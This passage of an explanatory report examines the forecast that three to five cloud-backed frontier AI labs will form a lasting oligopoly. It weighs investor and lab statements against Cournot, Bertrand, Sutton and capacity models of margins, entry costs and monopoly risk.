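# A Lasting Oligopoly of Cloud-Backed Frontier AI Labs: The Forecast and Its Evidence

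## The forecast and the claims it makes

Many people who build, finance or study artificial intelligence expect three to five companies to produce the most advanced AI models for years to come, each backed by a large cloud computing company that supplies money and chips. Economists call this an oligopoly, a market with so few sellers that each must take account of what the others do. The forecast has circulated since early 2023. It matters for prices, for who profits from AI, and for safety, since a few rivals might find it easier than many to slow down together.

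### Labs, clouds and the cost of a model

A frontier lab is a developer whose best models match or come close to the most capable available at the time. No official list exists. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates how much computing power AI developers use, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

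A hyperscaler is a company that runs very large data centres and rents out computing. The main ones are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google also builds frontier models, so it is both a hyperscaler and a frontier lab. Epoch AI distinguishes the computing a lab uses from the computing it owns, because some labs mainly rent. Companies other than the hyperscalers also rent out computing. SpaceX now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

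A developer pays to train a model and then to run it for customers. During training, thousands of specialised chips process trillions of words over weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve its output. The developer pays for this before it has anything to sell and cannot recover the money if the model disappoints or the firm gives up, so economists call it a sunk cost. Running the model for customers, which engineers call inference, uses chips and electricity for every request, so this cost grows with sales.

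Epoch AI, working from year-end projections reported by The Information, put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its computing bill for training and research at $4.1 billion. The gross margin was 40%, so serving its models cost Anthropic about $2.7 billion and left $1.8 billion. That was well short of the training and research bill, and Anthropic also had salaries to pay, so it lost heavily overall.

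This cost structure favours large sellers. A training run costs the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million use the model, so a lab with more customers spends less on training per customer. Labs also have to earn the money back quickly. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy quoted by Willison (2026), argued that they recover a significant fraction of the cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink.

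### Who made the forecast, and why

Elad Gil, a technology investor, gave an early and unusually explicit version of the forecast. His *AI Platforms, Markets, & Open Source*, from early 2023, described several possible markets for large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. One firm might dominate, as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does in advanced chips. Small specialised models or well-funded free ones might break up the market. Models might become so alike that brand and distribution would decide who won. Gil thought the most likely outcome in the near term was an oligopoly like the one in cloud computing, with OpenAI, Google and one or two others sharing the business.

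Gil based the forecast of an oligopoly on two observations. First, each generation of models cost far more than the last. Gil guessed that GPT-3 had cost up to about $10 million to train and GPT-4 perhaps as much as $100 million, and supposed that some later model would cost $1 billion. Few companies could keep up at $500 million or more per generation. Second, many of OpenAI's customers told Gil that they wanted a second supplier, for bargaining power or data privacy. Rising costs therefore limit the number of labs, but customer demand for an alternative keeps more than one in the market.

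The same post contains the idea of hyperscaler backing. Gil imagined a "proxy war" in which each incumbent would buy a large stake in a startup and supply it with data and distribution, while the startup carried the risk to brand and safety. Gil stressed that the pairings were made up: OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Google, Stability with Amazon and Cohere with Meta. In a footnote, Gil explained that a cloud company would want such a deal because it could exchange computing for shares and then book the startup's use of that computing as revenue.

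Gil's forecast had conditions that later retellings tend to omit. He expected the barrier to last "for some period of time", and only while bigger models kept getting better. If improvement levelled off, the market would fragment quickly. The oligopoly would also cover only the newest models, because a model one generation old might cost a tenth as much to reproduce, and a model two generations old a hundredth as much.

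Gil's later posts reach the same conclusion for somewhat different reasons. In *AI Market Clarity*, Gil described a settled group of model companies, often in partnership with hyperscalers, and thought new entrants unlikely because of the capital they would need. In *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, Gil (2026) added a memory chip shortage to the argument, suggesting that manufacturers could not expand fast enough for any lab to get well ahead by outspending the others before 2028, which would reinforce the oligopoly "for now". A shortage is weaker support for a lasting oligopoly than a permanent cost barrier, since it ends when the new factories open. Gil also allowed that a breakthrough kept inside one lab could make that lab dominant.

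Gil has a financial interest in the outcome, though mostly through companies that sell AI applications rather than through the labs. Gil's portfolio includes Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, and Perplexity, an AI search company. In *AI Market Clarity*, Gil also invites founders in fields such as accounting and security to get in touch. Founders who believe the model market is closed to new entrants have one more reason to start the kind of company Gil funds.

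The founders of the French company Mistral AI made the forecast in a 2023 pitch to investors, the *mistral.ai strategic memo*, which has a section headed "An oligopoly is shaping up". They named two barriers to entry: the machines and data that training requires, and the scarcity of people who had done it before. They expected most of the new industry's value to lie in the models and little in the products that other firms built on them. Smith and Lewin (2023) reported in *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* that the memo helped the company raise €105 million four weeks after its launch.

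The pitch works only if the barrier is high enough to protect profits but low enough for one more firm with the right researchers to get over it. Mistral's founders forecast that there would be few firms, but bet that theirs could still become one of them. Their plan did not require a hyperscaler's backing, because they meant to rent 1,536 Nvidia H100 chips from large cloud providers as ordinary customers.

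In October 2024, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI’s Act o1* described a market "stabilizing in an equilibrium" around Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google with DeepMind, and Meta. Two months later, in *AI in 2025*, Sequoia partner David Cahn counted five "finalists", adding xAI. Entrepreneur India listed two of the five, OpenAI and xAI, among Sequoia's own investments.

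The most prominent recent statement came from Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how AI labs would ever make a profit. Amodei replied that cloud computing has "three, maybe four" players and that AI would have about the same number. He said a new entrant would have to invest something like $100 billion and match skills that the incumbents had spent years acquiring, and that its entry would then lower the profits that had attracted it. He used a textbook model of competition among a few firms to argue that margins would be modest but above zero.

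Amodei's interest is the most obvious. Eight months after the interview, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American firm uses to register shares for public sale. The value of those shares depends heavily on whether a frontier lab can keep both its market position and its margins.

People with no commercial stake have also worried about concentration, sometimes from a different cause. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, written for the Brookings Institution, Tom Wheeler (2026) warned that a collapse in AI investment like the railroad busts could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first. His warning is a useful check on the investors' version, which mostly assumes that investment continues. The agreement among Gil, Sequoia, Mistral and Amodei should carry less weight because all four stood to gain from some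 part of what they predicted, and Gil and Amodei both reasoned from the same precedent, the cloud.

### Four claims in one

The forecast combines four claims: only a few firms will stay at the frontier, hyperscalers will finance and supply them, this arrangement will last, and the firms will make a profit. Any one of these could be false even if the other three are true.

Whether there are only a few firms depends on which ones are counted. In *AI Market Clarity*, Gil listed seven core companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) and said three or four of them were clearly winning. Gil left the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) for separate treatment, although their models did well on standard tests. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. Counts of "three to five" firms usually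 include only American companies.

The claim about hyperscalers fits some of Epoch AI's five labs better than others. OpenAI and Anthropic are young labs backed by cloud giants, while Google is itself a cloud giant. Meta can pay for its models with revenue from its social networks, and SpaceXAI belongs to a group that builds its own data centres and has capacity to rent out. So the number of labs could stay small even if every cloud company stopped investing in outside labs. But cloud companies gain revenue when a lab spends its money on their computing, and Gil pointed out that this gives them a reason to fund labs whether or not the labs are good investments. Hyperscaler money could therefore keep several labs running for years without any of them turning a profit.

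Anthropic's 40% gross margin in 2025 accounted for the cost of serving models but not of training them. The forecast's claim about profit is meaningful only if the money left after serving also covers training the next model. Having few competitors does not guarantee that. In the same essay that announced an equilibrium, Sequoia called the model business a "knife-fight" and noted that the price of using GPT-4 had fallen 98% since OpenAI's previous developer conference. *The Warring States Period*, an essay for investors from July 2026, describes five credible American competitors as a "fluid oligopoly" and expects pressure on their margins.

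Persistence causes the most confusion, because "stable" can mean that the number of leading firms stays small or that the same firms stay on top. An industry can have four leading companies in every decade and a different four each time. High entry costs help keep the number small by discouraging newcomers, but they do much less to protect an incumbent that trains one bad model or loses its backer's support. At the end of 2024, Sequoia reported that Inflection, Adept and Character had dropped out of the race and xAI had reached the front. Cahn expected the order among the five finalists to remain in dispute. Allowing for xAI's change of name, those finalists are the same five labs that Epoch AI was tracking in September 2026. This is mild evidence for stable membership, over less than two years of very heavy investment.

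The difference matters to anyone acting on the forecast. An investor in one lab needs that lab to survive. A regulator, or someone hoping that rivals will restrain one another, may only need the number of labs to stay small, although restraint is probably easier among firms that expect to compete with each other for years.

### Four possible markets

Maximilian Gahntz's *Who Wins AI?* (2026) helps show how much has to go right for the full forecast to come true. Gahntz advises the Economic Democracy Fund and is a fellow at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. He wants European governments to prevent the concentration that investors are counting on. He asks how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one, and combines the possible answers into four scenarios.

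| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Is capital a barrier to entry? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | No | Many companies catch up, and value moves to applications and distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | Yes | A few large producers sell much the same thing, and value gathers in infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | No | Many separate frontiers form, in fields where private data gives a lasting edge |
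| Big AI | No | Yes | A few companies with very large capital hold the frontier and can earn oligopoly profits |

Only the Big AI scenario matches the whole forecast. In that scenario, larger models keep improving, each generation needs more capital than the last, and only companies with capital on a hyperscaler's scale can keep up. Gahntz thinks only this scenario would justify investors' valuations of frontier labs. The match is slightly imperfect, because Big AI could just as well consist of hyperscalers building every frontier model themselves, with no independent labs to back. Gahntz also expects the suppliers of chips and computing to do well in all four scenarios, so a cloud company that funds a lab is far less exposed to a wrong forecast than the lab is.

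The claim that there will be only a few firms fails under both Generic AI and Specialized Frontiers, because a newcomer no longer needs a lot of capital. Gil foresaw versions of both in 2023, the first if improvement levelled off and the second if niche models proved as good as large ones.

Brent Crude AI, named after a benchmark grade of oil, is the easiest scenario to mistake for the forecast. Drilling is expensive, so oil producers are few and very large, but buyers hardly care which producer their oil comes from. Counting frontier labs would not distinguish this market from Big AI. The labs' finances might look very different, though, because customers who can switch suppliers at no loss have little reason to pay more than the lowest price.

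Amodei's answer to Patel falls on the Big AI side of that line. He argued that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things and differ more from one another than cloud services do. Sequoia's figure of a 98% price fall supports the other side, though a price can also drop that far because serving the model has become cheaper. Even models of equal quality might not be interchangeable to customers. Gil observed in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing was roughly equal to Google on many measures, but that Google had kept its position through its brand and by paying for distribution.

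## Why theory allows a few firms to last, and when it does not

Amodei told Patel that competition among a few AI labs would settle into a "Cournot equilibrium", a term from a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. In the model, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers purchase everything produced. Margins are lower than a monopolist's but above zero, even without an agreement among the firms. The model can also predict how many firms a market can support if it includes a cost of entry.

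### How fixed costs limit the number of firms

Suppose the price is P = a − Q/S, where Q is the combined output of all the firms, a is the price at which nobody buys, and S is the size of the market. If S doubles, buyers take twice as much at any given price. Each unit costs c to produce. For an AI lab, a unit could be a million words of model output, and c the cost of the computing that generates them.

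A firm that produces one more unit gains P − c on it. The extra unit also lowers the price by 1/S on all q units the firm was already selling. So the firm expands until the gain and the loss cancel, at P − c = q/S. If n identical firms all do this, total output is nq, and putting that into the demand equation gives:

- output per firm: q = S(a − c)/(n + 1)
- margin on each unit: P − c = (a − c)/(n + 1)
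- earnings per firm before fixed costs: S(a − c)²/(n + 1)²

The last line is the product of the first two. An extra competitor both takes customers and pushes down the price, which is why n + 1 is squared.

Now suppose each firm must pay a fixed cost before it can sell anything, as a lab must pay to train a model. Newcomers enter as long as they expect to earn that cost back. With a − c = 60 and S = 1, the figures are:

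| Number of firms | Margin on each unit | Earnings per firm before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 900 |
| 2 | 20 | 400 |
| 3 | 15 | 225 |
| 4 | 12 | 144 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 73 |

If the fixed cost is 100, five firms just break even. A sixth would earn 73 before the fixed cost and lose 27 after it, so it stays out. If the market then quadruples and the fixed cost stays at 100, there is room for eleven firms, each with a margin of 5. The general rule is n + 1 = (a − c)√(S/F), where F is the fixed cost. *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) uses a version in which buyers spend a fixed sum whatever the price. The number of firms is then √(S/F), where S is now total spending.

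At a fixed cost of 100, the five firms only break even. Firms can make a profit after fixed costs only because the number of firms must be whole. If the fixed cost were 150, three firms would each keep 75, while a fourth would lose 6 and have no reason to enter. This is Amodei's point about the newcomer with $100 billion, whose entry would eliminate the profit that attracted it. The protection is greatest when there are very few firms, because each additional firm then reduces everyone's earnings more.

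Because the model predicts only the number of firms, it supports the forecast that the number of labs will stay small but gives no reason to expect the same labs to stay on top.

### Why a bigger market may bring no new firms

The AI market has grown enormously, which would make room for more frontier labs if fixed costs stayed constant. But if the fixed cost in the example quadruples along with the market, the number of firms stays at five. The economist John Sutton explained why fixed costs might rise with market size. In some industries, technology sets the cost of entry, for example the price of the smallest efficient factory. In others, firms choose how much to spend on research or advertising to make their product more attractive. A larger market makes a better product worth more, so firms spend more on quality, and rivals have to match them or lose customers. Economists call such spending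 an endogenous sunk cost.

Ford and Stern set out a compact version of Sutton's 1991 model, in which buyers choose the product with the best ratio of quality to price. While the market is small, firms offer the minimum quality, and their number grows with the square root of the market's size. Past a critical size, firms start competing on quality, and their number slowly falls. In Ford and Stern's numerical example, this competition starts at a market size of 1,000, when there is room for about three firms. Their equations imply that the number then falls towards a limit of 2.6 as the market grows.

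That limit depends on how steeply the cost of quality rises. In the example, doubling quality takes roughly four times the spending. If it took 64 times the spending, firms would stop competing on quality sooner, and the market would support almost five firms. A forecast of three to five labs therefore depends on a guess about how much money it takes to make a model noticeably more valuable to customers.

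In Sutton's model, the few firms in the market do not earn high profits, because entry continues until spending on quality uses up the whole margin. The gains from a larger market go to customers. Ford and Stern found that prices rise somewhat after the switch, as the number of firms falls, but that quality rises much faster. So the forecast could be right that there will be few labs but wrong that they will be profitable.

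Sutton and Avner Shaked had already found a different reason why a market may have only a few firms, which applies even when entry costs almost nothing. *Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) considers products that all buyers rank in the same order, so everyone would choose the best one if prices were equal. Quality is fixed in the model, and firms compete only on price. If a better product costs only slightly more to make, the firms with the best products can cut their prices so far that nobody would buy a worse product even if it were sold at cost.

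In a hypothetical market, two firms sell products that each cost $10 to make, and one product is twice as good as the other. A buyer's satisfaction is the product's quality multiplied by the money left after paying for it, and buyers' incomes are spread evenly between $60 and $100. If the better firm charges $35, the poorest buyer is equally happy with its product or the inferior one at $10, and everyone richer prefers the better one. The inferior firm therefore cannot sell anything without losing money. The better firm would not charge more than $35, because it would lose more from lower sales than it gained from the higher margin. It therefore takes the whole market, regardless of the market's size.

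If incomes instead start at $20 and the inferior firm sells at cost, the better firm does best by charging $32.50 and leaving buyers with incomes below $55 to its rival. The inferior firm can then raise its price a little and survive. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* argues more generally that if buyers differ enough in what they will pay for quality, the number of firms grows with the market.

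This condition makes the theory hard to apply to AI. A company automating difficult software work may pay a very high price for a better model, while one that sorts customer emails may be content with last year's. Better models also often need more computing per request, whereas Shaked and Sutton's limit requires the cost of each unit to rise only slowly with quality. Their argument fits buyers with demanding tasks much better than it fits the market as a whole.

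Sutton's 1998 book added a further condition, summarised in Vahaly's review, *Technology and Market Structure*. Research spending must raise what customers are willing to pay, and success in one part of the market must carry over to the others. Otherwise a firm that outspends everyone wins only its own part of the market, and many low-spending rivals survive elsewhere. General-purpose models seem to meet this condition. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) points out that the same model can edit text, plan holidays, check computer code and give health advice, so one training run serves many industries. The condition would fail in the market that Gahntz calls Specialized Frontiers, where private data gives different firms an advantage in different fields.

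The economist George Symeonidis's study of British manufacturing gives the theory some support. It found that larger markets were less concentrated where technology set the cost of entry, but that this relationship did not hold in industries that spent heavily on research or advertising. Shaked and Sutton (1987), in *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure*, had argued that some industries must stay concentrated no matter how large the economy becomes. But the theory gives only a minimum level of concentration. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, notes that this minimum can be quite low and that real markets can be more concentrated than it requires. Sutton's work can therefore explain why the frontier might not support dozens of labs, but it cannot rule out a frontier with only one or two.

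### Amodei's model of a profitable lab

Anthropic had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028. Patel asked why it would not reinvest the money in more powerful AI instead. Amodei answered with a simplified example of a lab, using round numbers that he stressed were not Anthropic's. The lab buys $100 billion of computing a year. Half of it serves customers and brings in $150 billion of revenue, and the other half trains new models. After paying for all its computing, the lab has a profit of $50 billion, before salaries and other costs.

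A lab covers its computing bill if its gross margin on serving customers is larger than the share of its computing that goes to training. The lab in Amodei's example does, with a gross margin of 67% and a training share of 50%. On Epoch AI's figures for 2025, Anthropic did not, because its margin was 40% and training and research took about 60% of its computing bill.

The simplified lab must order its computing long before it knows how many customers it will have. If customers use only $30 billion worth, revenue falls to $90 billion and the lab loses $10 billion, though it has $70 billion of computing left for research. If they use $70 billion worth, revenue reaches $210 billion and profit $110 billion, but only $30 billion of computing is left for research. Amodei concluded that a lab makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. A single profitable year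 at any lab may therefore mean only that it underestimated demand.

Amodei said diminishing returns would keep the lab from putting more than half of its computing into training. He believes that performance rises with the logarithm of computing, so each equal improvement requires multiplying spending by the same factor. Raising the training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion, a factor of 1.4, would bring about 15% of the improvement from a tenfold increase. At the simplified lab's prices, that extra $20 billion of computing could instead serve customers who bring in $60 billion in revenue, if there is enough demand.

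Patel pointed out that the three existing leading firms were not making a profit. Amodei attributed this to the growth in training costs. A model that cost $1 billion to train might bring in $4 billion and cost another $1 billion to serve, for a profit of $2 billion. But if the lab is also spending $10 billion to train the next model, it loses money overall even though each model is profitable. Amodei expects this to end because computing has been tripling every year, which is much faster than the economy can grow. He guessed that even with powerful AI, economic growth might reach 10 or 20% a year.

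Patel objected that a lab that stopped buying bigger training runs would have perhaps two months of profit before rivals overtook it and its margin disappeared. Amodei replied that spending would level off across the whole industry, with every lab still training new models but spending roughly the same on each as on the last. That could happen if money or chips ran short for everyone at once. It is less convincing that each lab would choose this separately, because a lab gains most from raising its spending when its rivals have stopped raising theirs.

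Amodei's diminishing returns are also in some tension with Sutton's explanation of why labs stay few. If extra spending buys little that customers value, labs have less reason to keep raising the cost of entry. The two are compatible only if customers pay a great deal for small improvements. Zhang and Zhang (2026) make this assumption in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a theoretical model of the AI industry. They accept that technical gains become harder to achieve, but assume that their economic value accelerates as models cross thresholds such as being able to write working code. If they are right, the market will hold fewer labs, and each will find it harder to limit training to half its computing.

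In Cournot's model, the gross margin as a share of the price equals 1 divided by (n × e), where n is the number of firms and e is the percentage by which total demand falls when the price rises by 1%. With three labs and e equal to 1, the margin is 33%, which is half of what Amodei assumed and too little to pay for training on the scale he described. Three labs could reach 67% only if demand were quite insensitive to price, with e at 0.5.

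Demand for AI may be far more sensitive to price than that. Zhang and Zhang argue that when model output becomes cheaper, developers redesign their software to use much more of it, for example by having a model reason through hundreds of steps instead of answering at once. Under the conditions they set out, e is greater than 1. If e were 1.5, three Cournot firms would earn a margin of only 22%.

Amodei's appeal to Cournot shows why margins need not fall to zero, but a few labs selling identical models would probably not earn enough to finance the simplified lab he describes. His argument therefore depends mostly on his claim that Claude, GPT and Gemini are good at different things. A customer who strongly prefers one model will pay more for it, so the margin can exceed what Cournot's formula for identical products allows.

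### The case for a price war

In 1883 another French mathematician, Joseph Bertrand, criticised Cournot for having firms choose quantities when real firms usually set prices. Suppose two firms sell identical products that cost 40 to make, and one charges 60. The other can charge 59 and take every customer. The first responds with 58, and the undercutting continues until both charge 40. Two firms are enough to eliminate the margin, whereas in Cournot's model even ten firms keep some of it.

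In their 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the writer Akash Kapur argue that selling access to AI models comes unusually close to Bertrand's conditions. They say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform much alike, and that customers can see this from hundreds of public tests. The labs also have similar costs, because new methods spread quickly between them. Each can serve the whole world, unlike a railway, which competes only where its tracks run. Software that routes requests to any provider makes switching easy. Narayanan and Kapur think collusion on price is very unlikely, because models slightly behind the frontier also compete for the same customers.

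The two sides disagree most directly about whether models are interchangeable. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra took data from a public ranking in which users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. OpenAI's top model was expected to beat Google's about 55% of the time and Anthropic's about 58%. Korinek and Vipra concluded that the models were close substitutes, and noted reports that prices barely covered the cost of serving the models.

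Those scores are two years old, and they could not have settled the matter anyway. A result near 50% could mean that users see little difference between two models, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other, which is what Amodei claims happens across different kinds of work. Margins depend on how many customers leave when a rival cuts its price, and votes on the quality of answers do not measure that. Anthropic's 40% gross margin in 2025 is hard to reconcile with pure Bertrand competition, though Narayanan and Kapur would reply that a temporary shortage of computing has kept prices up.

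They do not expect labs to make up for thin margins through volume. Estimates of investment in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s run from $4 trillion to $8 trillion. To recover that over five years at a net margin of 5%, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of current world output. The calculation covers the whole industry, including chipmakers and cloud companies, so it shows that some part of it needs much higher margins than airlines earn, but not that any particular lab must fail.

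A permanent price war could drive labs out of the market as well as reduce their profits. If price falls to the cost of serving customers, no lab recovers the cost of training, and labs drop out until one remains or someone finds a way to charge more. Symeonidis found a similar pattern in British manufacturing, where industries with tougher price competition became more concentrated. A few labs with interchangeable models might coexist as long as investors cover their losses, but nothing in Bertrand's model would keep them in business after that.

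Narayanan and Kapur expect the labs to escape price competition by selling products built on top of models. Customers can swap one model for another more easily than they can replace a product such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Business software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades because their customers find it hard to leave. ChatGPT has long brought in most of OpenAI's revenue, but in early 2026 Anthropic still earned most of its revenue by selling outside developers access to its models.

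AI products could become at least as hard to leave. A company's assistant accumulates memory, documents and customised workflows, and employees get used to how it works. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back. Narayanan and Kapur think companies would become most attached to "digital workers", AI agents that are embedded in teams and pick up knowledge that nobody has written down. They cite Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major AI company.

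The labs may not win that contest. Salesforce, SAP and other established suppliers control the systems that hold much of the data the labs would need. Microsoft and Google can add AI to software that businesses already pay for, which makes the AI look free. Before they sign, large customers can insist on being able to move their data. Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge these obstacles. They also note that Bertrand's model describes a single round of pricing with no switching costs, so it does not describe the industry exactly.

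Cournot and Sutton explain why there might be few labs, but not which ones. Lock-in, if it occurs, would strengthen the forecast by protecting particular firms, because a newcomer with an equally good model would still have to persuade customers to abandon what they have built around the old one. But the protected firms could be Microsoft and Google, with the independent labs reduced to suppliers.

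### Chips bought in advance

Whether Cournot's or Bertrand's model fits better depends partly on how quickly a lab can expand. In the model from David Kreps and José Scheinkman's 1983 paper *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, two firms build capacity before they compete on price. Although the second stage is Bertrand competition, the firms end up with Cournot's quantities and price.

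For example, suppose demand is P = 100 − Q and each unit costs 40, of which 30 pays for chips bought in advance and 10 for the electricity to run them. This is the earlier example with a − c = 60 and two firms, so Cournot's model predicts an output of 20 each and a price of 60. Suppose each firm has bought exactly enough chips for 20 units. The price stays at 60 because neither firm gains by changing it. A firm that charged 59 would sell no more, since it is already selling everything it can produce, and one that charged 61 would lose one sale and earn 969 instead of 1,000 after electricity. The firms could have bought more chips, but each knew that more capacity would bring the price down.

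The result weakens as capacity grows, and eventually fails. If each firm can produce 30 units, the price falls to 40, which just covers the full cost. Beyond that capacity, no price is stable, because each firm wants to undercut its rival when the rival charges a lot and to raise its own price when the rival is fully booked. Once either firm could serve the entire market alone, the price drops to 10, which covers the cost of electricity but none of what the firms spent on chips.

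The AI industry has some of the features that Kreps and Scheinkman's model requires. Amodei told Patel that data centres take a year or two to build and reserve, so labs commit themselves before they know their sales. He also said that a lab would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion of computing for a year in which it earned $800 billion. That risk makes each lab order cautiously, and the resulting scarcity supports everyone's prices.

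Labs differ from Kreps and Scheinkman's firms because they can use the same chips for research or for serving customers. Amodei's simplified lab could double its sales by suspending training, so the number of chips it buys does not strictly limit its sales. But as long as better models are worth a lot, a lab will refuse to serve customers at a price near the cost of electricity, because the chips are worth more to it in research. If progress slows, research becomes less valuable and the lab has more reason to cut prices.

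Zhang and Zhang give a formula for how scarce computing affects prices. The price of a model's output equals the basic cost of running it, plus a congestion premium, plus a markup that depends on the lab's market share. The congestion premium is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of the lab's capacity in use, so it is five times as high at 90% use as at 50%. Most of this premium disappears when computing becomes plentiful. The markup remains because Zhang and Zhang assume that customers have different tastes and will not all leave for a slightly cheaper rival.

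Plentiful computing would therefore show how much of today's margins comes from real differences between models. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects shortages to sustain the labs' high margins, while Narayanan and Kapur expect new data centres and more efficient software to end them. Korinek and Vipra observed in 2024 that high returns on scarce chips encourage investment in making more. But a shortage can last a long time if demand keeps growing as fast as supply. Kreps and Scheinkman's result fails only if the labs have enough spare capacity to take each other's customers, which cheaper chips alone do not guarantee.

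### One lab or many

Even if margins hold up, rising costs could turn a small group of labs into a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra warned that the cost of the best models was growing so fast that a market of a given size could support fewer and fewer such models. They noted that the market was growing too, and did not claim to know which would grow faster. Suppose the Cournot example starts with five firms, and the market doubles each year while the fixed cost triples. There is then room for three firms after one year, two after three years and one after four. If the market and the fixed cost grow at the same rate, all five can stay.

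Data from customers could have a similar effect. A better model attracts more users, whose questions and corrections provide training data that improves the next model. Zhang and Zhang argue that this loop destroys a balanced oligopoly if labs collect useful data fast enough relative to the rate at which it goes out of date. The leader then keeps gaining until it has the whole market, whereas small advantages fade if the relative rate of collection is below a critical level.

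Zhang and Zhang's calculation does not support such a clear threshold. In a steady state, a lab's stock of data already reflects how fast it collects data and how fast the data ages, so both rates cancel out of the published condition. The condition then depends only on how strong the loop is relative to the force that pulls labs back together. With their baseline values for four labs, the loop comes to about 1.6 and the opposing force to 0.6. By their own formula, the baseline they describe as stable should tip towards monopoly. The mechanism may still be real, but their model does not establish how strong it has to be.

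In one simulation, a lab permanently raises its research spending by half while its three rivals keep their spending plans unchanged, and it captures nearly the whole market within five years. Real competitors would presumably respond, so the simulation mainly shows what happens to labs that fail to keep up. In the same economic model, a leader that stops investing loses nearly 30% of the value of its AI model each year when the frontier advances by 10%. Individual labs face this danger even if the market always has four labs.

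Customer data alone probably would not create a monopoly. Korinek and Vipra note that customer data is not the main source of improvement in models. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data feedback loops can favour firms that are behind if each additional piece of data helps less than the last. ChatGPT users gain little directly when other people join, unlike users of a social network. According to Narayanan and Kapur, businesses have so far been reluctant to let labs train on their data, although one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start the feedback loop.

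Automated AI research is the more serious route to monopoly. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best internal models uses them to build the next generation faster than its rivals can. The leader pulls further ahead as long as progress does not become harder too quickly. At the extreme, a lab whose model could improve itself without human help would get far ahead of its rivals.

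Whether automating research widens the leading lab's lead depends on how research speed rises with capability. Suppose one lab's models are 20% more capable than another's. If research speed is proportional to capability, the leader improves by 20% more each month than its rival, and its lead stays at 20%. If speed rises with the square of capability, the leader improves by 44% more and pulls away. If speed rises only with the square root, because the remaining problems are harder, the leader improves by less than 10% more and its percentage lead shrinks. Automation can therefore make every lab much faster without making the market more concentrated.

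The early evidence shows extensive automation but does not settle which of these cases applies. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, but he called this a weak measure of productivity and said some parts of AI research were moving more slowly than coding. Narayanan and Kapur consider a sudden, decisive lead highly implausible and leave the detailed argument to a longer paper. Their commodity argument depends heavily on this judgement, since a lab with far better models than its rivals would face no price war.

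Amodei also said that if AI models can build other AI models, the ability to make them could spread through the economy and remove the incumbents' advantage in expertise. He thought this would happen only long after AI had become extremely capable, and that it would make almost every industry easier to enter. Patel suggested that the AI industry might be especially vulnerable to new entrants, because AI research depends so much on raw intelligence and its ideas already spread so fast.

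How automation affects competition depends partly on whether the leading lab sells access to its best model. If it does, rivals and newcomers can use the model for their own research. Keeping the model for internal use protects the lab's lead but gives up revenue. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest that governments could ensure outsiders get quick access to the leading labs' best tools and require labs to share research results. They acknowledge that both measures could conflict with safety.

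Spreading the knowledge would not by itself give newcomers the means to use it. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue in *Old Moats for New Models* that patents and secrecy will not keep competitors out for long. They still expect a concentrated market, because incumbents control other things a lab needs, including computing, private training data and user feedback. Even if an AI system replaced every researcher at a new lab, the lab would still need chips for training. The likely result would be what Gahntz calls Brent Crude AI, a market in which a few very rich producers sell much the same thing.

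Automation could also make training cheaper. In the Cournot example, cutting the fixed cost from 100 to 25 makes room for eleven firms instead of five, just as quadrupling the market did. But by Sutton's argument, if customers still pay more for the best model, the leading labs will spend their savings on larger training runs, and the cost of competing with them will rise again.

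## The cost of staying at the frontier and who can pay it

If the leading labs put every saving back into larger training runs, their spending should keep rising even as computing gets cheaper. Their spending has risen, but how much a rival would need to keep up depends on which costs one counts.

### The training run and everything around it

The narrowest measure of cost covers only the final training run, which produces the model a lab releases. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates costs for up to 45 models by three methods. The first multiplies the price of the chips by the fraction of their working life the run uses, then adds electricity. If a run occupies $400 million of chips for three months and the chips last four years, its chip cost is a sixteenth of the price, or $25 million. The second method uses what a cloud company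 would charge to rent the same chips. The third includes the pay of the researchers who developed the model.

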